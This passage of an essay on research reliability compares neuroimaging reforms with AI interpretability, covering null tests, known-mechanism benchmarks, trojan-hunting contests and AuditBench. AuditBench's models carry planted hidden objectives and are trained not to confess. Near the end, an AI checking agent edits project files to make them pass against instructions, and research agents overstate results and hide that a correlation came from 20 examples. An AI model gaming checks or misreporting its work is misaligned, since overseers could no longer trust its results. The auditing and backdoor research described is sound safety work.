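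They also recommend planned early looks at the data. A team might decide to scan at most 60 people, test the data after 30, and stop if the result is already clear. Testing twice at p < 0.05 would give more than 5% false positives, so each test uses a stricter threshold of about p < 0.029 to keep the total at 5%. Stopping at 30 saves half of the scanning costs. However, this method tends to overestimate the size of an effect, because the study stops when the effect happens to look large.

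Consortium data can also help small laboratories by showing how reliable small task studies are. Sadil and Lindquist use two of the largest datasets to study this in *From Maps to Models*, because researchers still have to interpret pilot data and older papers.

### Many teams and many analyses

Giving the same data to many teams, as in the 70-team study, is too much work to become routine. A single laboratory can instead analyze its own data in many ways, but its members may not think of choices that outsiders would make.

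A newer project of this kind, reported by Meryem Yücel and colleagues in 2025, had fairly encouraging results. Thirty-eight teams analysed two datasets from near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen in the brain by shining light through the scalp. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on the results for whole groups, especially where earlier research strongly supported the hypothesis. They agreed less about individuals, though better data helped. Teams can still agree and be wrong, since those that expect the same answer may all make choices that lead to it.

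### Whether findings became more reliable

The most direct attempt to show that such reforms make findings replicate was a 2023 paper by John Protzko and colleagues, which reported a very high replication rate for four psychology laboratories using preregistration, large samples and open methods. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the researchers had wrongly stated that they had preregistered all the analyses. The retraction removed the best-known evidence that these practices work, though it doesn't show that they fail. The paper is also an extreme case of a more common problem, in which researchers use the language of a reform without doing what it requires. In Yeung's later study of papers citing Lieberman and Cunningham, 67 of 225 mentioned the "balance" between false positives and missed effects, usually without explaining how the researchers had chosen their own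 threshold.

Larger samples alone haven't solved the problem either. Klapwijk and colleagues describe a 2019 study that looked for correlations between grey matter volume and psychological measures in healthy adults. The researchers repeatedly drew random groups from one large dataset and checked whether a correlation found in one group appeared in the same place in another. It often didn't, even with 200 to 300 people in each group.

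Positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a small amount of radioactive tracer in the brain, is a rough comparison for fMRI because PET researchers have adopted far fewer of these reforms. Naseri and colleagues found no PET studies among 32 imaging preregistrations filed between 2019 and 2022. They also found few standard pipelines or shared datasets for PET. If the reforms had made fMRI much more reliable, PET might now be noticeably less reliable than fMRI, but nobody seems to have measured this.

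Naseri and colleagues tried to reproduce the published PET measurements of 11 people from a large study of Alzheimer's disease. The documentation left out several steps, one program needed a file format that the study's website didn't provide, and they had to contact the original team for help. Their values closely matched the published ones, with an R² of at least 0.98. Better documentation would have saved them a lot of time but would hardly have changed their results.

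## Which reforms carry over to interpretability

Brain imaging researchers know something about which reforms change how they work, but very little about which make findings more reliable. How much of this applies to interpretability depends on how similar the two fields' problems are.

### The argument from neuroimaging

The argument for borrowing neuroimaging's reforms is that researchers in both fields work under similar conditions. They search a vast number of possibilities, choose among many reasonable analyses, have no known right answer to compare with, and judge results largely by whether they look plausible. These conditions led to many convincing but false results in brain imaging, so we should expect the same in interpretability.

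A stricter statistical threshold, brain imaging's standard remedy for chance findings in large searches, helps less in interpretability, though the search spaces there are also vast. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, so heads alone could form 2¹⁴⁴ circuits (about 2 × 10⁴³). In a small demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some dimensions of a random network's activations seem to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations, but a probe on the same network would still do better than guessing because it uses real information from the input.

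Analysts' choices matter in both fields, and even the same analyst can reach different answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six published circuits and group them by function. They ran the analysis three times for each circuit and the grouping five times for each analysis. The results varied substantially between runs, although the network and tools stayed the same.

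Interpretability only partly shares neuroimaging's lack of known right answers. Nobody knows the full mechanism of a large language model, but researchers can build small networks whose mechanism they do know, which neuroscientists can't do with brains.

As noted earlier, one in three papers introducing explanation methods relied only on examples that looked plausible. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) also says that most researchers evaluate their tools in ad hoc ways and that saliency methods often struggle to beat trivial baselines.

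The analogy with neuroimaging is therefore a good reason to look for false results in interpretability, and people who looked have found them. It is less useful for choosing remedies.

### What is different about a network

Null tests and direct replication should suit interpretability better than they suited brain imaging, because an interpretability researcher can rerun exactly the same computation, change any activation, and make a random copy of a network in seconds.

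Other reforms suit interpretability less well. Registered reports require a review of the plan before the experiment, and that review can take up a good part of a model's useful life, because companies replace their models within months. Neuroimaging doesn't have this problem, since the human brain will be much the same in ten years. Many interpretability findings also appear as preprints or company posts, so there is often no editor to return a paper that uses a bad threshold.

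Findings also may not transfer from one network to another. Biderman and colleagues write that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. We usually don't know whether a circuit in GPT-2 Small also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy trained from another random starting point. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits across training and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent. That is encouraging, but the best-studied circuits are in old models. Four of the six that Haklay and colleagues collected are in versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

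Larger samples, one of the main reforms in brain imaging, won't settle which of several equally good explanations is right. Méloux and colleagues trace this ambiguity to two sources, with different remedies. Probes, saliency maps and SAEs mostly suffer from underspecification, where the method allows so many explanations that several fit. A more restricted method, such as a less flexible probe, reduces the problem. Circuit analysis mostly suffers from overdetermination, as in the earlier example with two pathways, and researchers need more kinds of intervention to resolve it.

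If some explanation answers every test question correctly, testing on fewer questions never removes ambiguity about which explanation is best. An explanation that gets 100 questions right also gets any 50 of them right, so a shorter list can only add to the explanations tied for first place.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test an interpretability tool on a network built to run a program they wrote. Tracr, released in 2023, translates short programs in a language called RASP directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. These weights look very different from those of a trained network. InterpBench, a collection from 2025, therefore retrains such networks so that the components with assigned jobs keep them, the other components contribute as little as possible, and the weights look more natural.

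In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. The agents received each circuit with a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, they had to form a hypothesis, test it by intervening on the network, and describe what the component does. They also had to work out the whole circuit's task, such as counting or sorting.

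| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role, out of five roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose task the agent described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Choosing among the five roles at random would score about 20%, but that is a weak baseline for judging the 79% score. The benchmark has 120 MLP layers and 43 attention components. Three of the roles occur 120 times in total and the other two occur 43 times, which suggests that each role belongs to one type of component. If so, always choosing the most common role for each type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without running any experiments. The written descriptions are a harder test, and no agent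 scored above 0.59 on them.

Khan and colleagues found that the stronger agents usually began with hypotheses that fitted their observations. The agents more often went wrong later, through incomplete tests, code errors or hypotheses they never resolved.

Shared benchmarks don't always have a known answer. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit-finding methods, scores a circuit by its faithfulness to the full network. In the two-pathway network described earlier, three different circuits would get a perfect score on a test like this.

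Another option is to use published analyses as the answer key, as Haklay and colleagues did. Their agent seemed competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own. When they asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for sentences with Mary and John, it listed the individual heads and their functions from memory. When they mixed random noise into the experimental results, performance fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone.

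Some of the labels in the answer key were doubtful. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't need an answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They used this to score how cohesive groups of heads were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, which is clearly better than chance but still indicates weak cohesion.

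### Do artificial networks resemble real ones?

Critics of such benchmarks have a point, because researchers can't be sure which mechanism a network learned in ordinary training, and a network forced to learn a particular mechanism may differ from networks that learned freely. The circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark average about two components, while the published circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 heads.

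This is a good reason not to assume that a tool that works on a small artificial network will work on a language model. Failure on a small network is more informative, because a tool that can't explain two components is unlikely to explain 26. But a tool might fail only because it depends on some regularity that ordinary training produces and compiled weights lack. InterpBench's weights are more natural, so failures there are easier to interpret.

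Khan and colleagues also tested a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. This test is more realistic, but its answer is less certain because "correct" here means agreeing with a published analysis. A tool that does well on both kinds of test deserves more trust than one that does well on either alone.

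### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a network without knowing the rest of its mechanism, then ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest of this kind. The organisers trained an image classifier with 16 trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer. For example, a carrot in the picture could make it answer "drum".

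Entrants knew 12 of the triggers and had to produce pictures or captions that helped other people recognise them. People using the best earlier tool had picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time (guessing would give 12.5%), and one entry beat that rate. The other four triggers were secret. Two of the five entries identified all four, and the five together got 15 of 20 right. Triggers based on an object or a patch were generally easier to find than those based on an overall style, such as a wood-grain look across the whole picture.

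Both entries with a perfect score compared the classifier with one without trojans. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a new model may not have a clean version to compare it with. Casper and colleagues describe trojan hunting as a basic sanity check, since not all real faults resemble trojans.

In similar exercises with language models, auditors look for hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But a team that knows the answer can't take part again, so Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in each of several copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each copy on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then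 used one of two methods to train it not to confess. These combinations gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A trial counted as successful if any guess was right. Each set of tools had 896 trials, 16 per model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of trials when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the chat format.

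Tools that look inside the network did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE and 1 of 16 without one, but in 15 with text completion. On the hardest models, 9 of 12 tools made the agent perform worse, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

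These results depend on how the agents used the tools. In two thirds of the attempts where agents had the basic version of text completion, they never tried it. In one case, an SAE displayed features about competitive programming, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent didn't follow them up. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

They also depend on how the researchers planted the flaws. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, perhaps partly because it led the models to produce text like those documents. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

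The success rates would be easier to interpret with a null test in which agents audit an unaltered model. If each guess had an independent 4% chance of matching the behaviour by luck, at least one of ten guesses would match 34% of the time. The real rate of lucky matches may be much lower, and the comparison between tools doesn't depend on it. But we need to know that rate before reading 35.5% as the share of flaws an auditor would discover rather than guess by luck.

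### Reporting what an explanation is for

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report more whenever they claim to explain a network. For example, a team might claim that 20 attention heads complete sentences about Mary and John.

1. **State the target.** The team says which sentences the claim covers, which interventions the circuit should predict, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They also report how much error remains.
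2. **Quantify uncertainty.** They repeat the search with different prompts, random seeds and settings, and report how much the circuit changes. If several circuits do equally well, they report all of them.
3. **Test against nulls.** They run the same search on suitable alternatives, such as networks with random weights.
4. **State the scope.** They say whether the circuit only describes the network or also predicts the effect of interventions, and which other explanations remain possible.

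A team can still choose a target that favours its own explanation, but readers can then see the choice. A paper does not need to include the mathematics, as long as its authors could supply these details if asked.

Méloux and colleagues argue that the extra work need not take much computation, even for large models. Researchers can reuse stored activations when resampling the data, and a test can work with as few as 20 null networks. Some nulls, such as rotating the activations or shuffling the labels, need at most one extra run of the network.

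The case for null tests is convincing for probes but less so for circuit searches, which researchers have to repeat for every null network. If one search takes three hours, 20 nulls take 60 hours. For an SAE, researchers have to train a new autoencoder on each random network. The nulls that take the least compute, such as rotation, don't suit every claim. Finding every explanation that fits equally well is harder still, because researchers can check all the possible circuits only in tiny networks. In a language model, repeated searches will reveal only some of the alternatives.

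The proposal exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This seems reasonable, since requiring 20 null runs for every hunch would discourage people from exploring networks. But a team could abuse the exemption by calling its work exploratory when a reviewer asks for a null test, then presenting the result in the abstract as a discovery. Editors could prevent this by granting the exemption only when the abstract calls the result a hypothesis.

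More specialised checklists are also appearing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use methods such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. They want researchers to state the mathematical choices that determine the result, including how they define an absent input.

Suppose a network receives income and tax paid, which rise exactly in step, but predicts loan repayment from income alone. SHAP can replace a missing income with a random value from the population. Income then gets all the credit, because changing the tax figure doesn't change the prediction. SHAP can instead estimate the missing income from the tax figure. Either input is then enough to determine the prediction, so each gets half the credit. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell whether the network uses tax.

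Such proposals are easier to find than evidence that people follow them. Leavitt and Morcos had already asked in 2020 for explicit null hypotheses, more measurement and experiments with users. In medicine and brain imaging, as described earlier, checklists achieved little unless someone enforced them.

### Would better methods make this unnecessary?

Better tools would help interpretability, and some failures are specific to one method, but that doesn't make tools a higher priority than statistics. As Méloux and colleagues point out, many of the improvements so far have been statistical, such as limiting a probe's flexibility or comparing it with a random baseline. Showing that a new tool is better than the old one takes the same kind of comparison.

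Others would judge a tool only by whether it is useful in practice. This avoids some arguments about which explanation is the true one, because if an auditor finds the hidden flaw, it may not matter that several circuits explain it equally well. But usefulness also has to be measured against a baseline. Finding a third of the flaws in AuditBench with an SAE would not show that the SAE is useful if the same auditor finds slightly more by chatting with the model.

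### Where to publish a correction

Interpretability researchers do publish negative results. Abdelhalim and colleagues, whose tests on word vectors were discussed earlier, called their paper a "post-mortem". They also tried to interpret which words a network's attention heads connect. When they shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores, the pictures of these connections still looked linguistically structured.

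*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses what happens after a flawed paper appears. The largest machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction, and they can't force anyone to withdraw one. Critics turn instead to blogs, social media or less visible journals. One critique in the online journal Distill had only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

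Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to create a separate track for reviewing and publishing critiques, with the original authors taking part in the review. They chose the name "refutations and critiques" over "reproducibility" because a result can be repeatable and still support the wrong conclusion. In one of their examples, a Nature paper and two prominent conference papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally develop activity patterns like those in mammals' brains. Later work, some of it by Schaeffer, found that the patterns came from the researchers' subtle design choices rather than the training task, so rerunning the original code would probably have confirmed the result. Similarly, a saliency map that looks convincing on a random network will look convincing each time the analysis is rerun.

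This track is still a proposal, but a related one exists. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement, the challenge began in 2018 and had never before had a dedicated place at a major conference. The announcement says that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

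NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. Papers must first be accepted by the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, and they don't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. They must also concern work published in leading conferences or journals since 2025. A paper about *Towards Monosemanticity* would not qualify, because Anthropic put that work online itself, in 2023. The conference opens on 6 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track will change what researchers cite or do. Economics gives reason for caution, because critiques there were cited far less than the papers they criticised, even when both appeared in the same prestigious journal.

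### AI agents as researchers and checkers

AI agents can now produce interpretability papers faster than people can check them, but they can also do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a project's report, inspects and reruns its code, and tests whether the findings hold on new data or models. They used it on 30 projects. Ten were replications of known results by AI agents, ten were open-ended research by AI agents, and ten were written by people.

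More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims were consistent with the plan and the evidence. The most common consistency failure was a missing test of statistical significance. In one project, an AI agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported a circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full network's. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it was calculated from only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72.

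The figures of 90% and 80% may exaggerate the problem. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project, and an item counted as failed if any run failed it. If each run had a 5% chance of wrongly failing each item, and these errors were independent, a project with no faults would still have a 79% chance of failing at least one of ten items. Checking research this way therefore creates a multiple comparisons problem. Real errors would probably overlap between runs, which would lower the 79% figure, and the human reviewers mostly agreed with the agent's judgements.

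Those reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others that the reviewers had not noticed. It typically took under half an hour for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human-written one, while the reviewers spent 2.2 hours on average. The agent's agreement with the reviewers depended heavily on running the code. It fell from above 80% to about 45% on average when Bai and colleagues gave the agent only the written report, or the code without permission to run it.

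The three reviewers were all co-authors, and only one looked at each project. In early tests, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to make it pass, despite instructions not to. It also occasionally changed code it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and tracking every change.

So agents add both results and checks, and the balance depends on who runs the checks. A team has an obvious reason to use an agent to produce results and less reason to pay for one that may reject them. Conferences could require a rerun before review, which would take computing time but little human effort. Using the same checker everywhere would carry the same risk as using one brain imaging pipeline everywhere. Different models may also miss the same errors. In Haklay and colleagues' study, Claude did the research and GPT-5 judged it, and both showed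 signs of having memorised the same published circuit.

### Checking laboratories' claims from outside

Outside researchers can apply these checks to a company's work only if the company releases enough of it, as Google DeepMind did with its SAEs. AuditBench comes partly from Anthropic, so it isn't an outside review. But Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, training data and auditing agent for others to test.

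When a company explains the inner workings of a model whose weights are private, outsiders lose the advantages that interpretability has over brain imaging. They can't repeat the analysis, intervene on the network or randomize its weights. The company could repeat the analysis on an open model, though the result might not carry over to the private one.

A blind exercise could test the company's tools without making the weights public. An outside group would choose a set of flaws, one team at the company would train them into copies of the model, and the interpretability team would have to find them. The outside group would need to include some unaltered copies and vary how the flaws are planted, since the planting method made a large difference in AuditBench.
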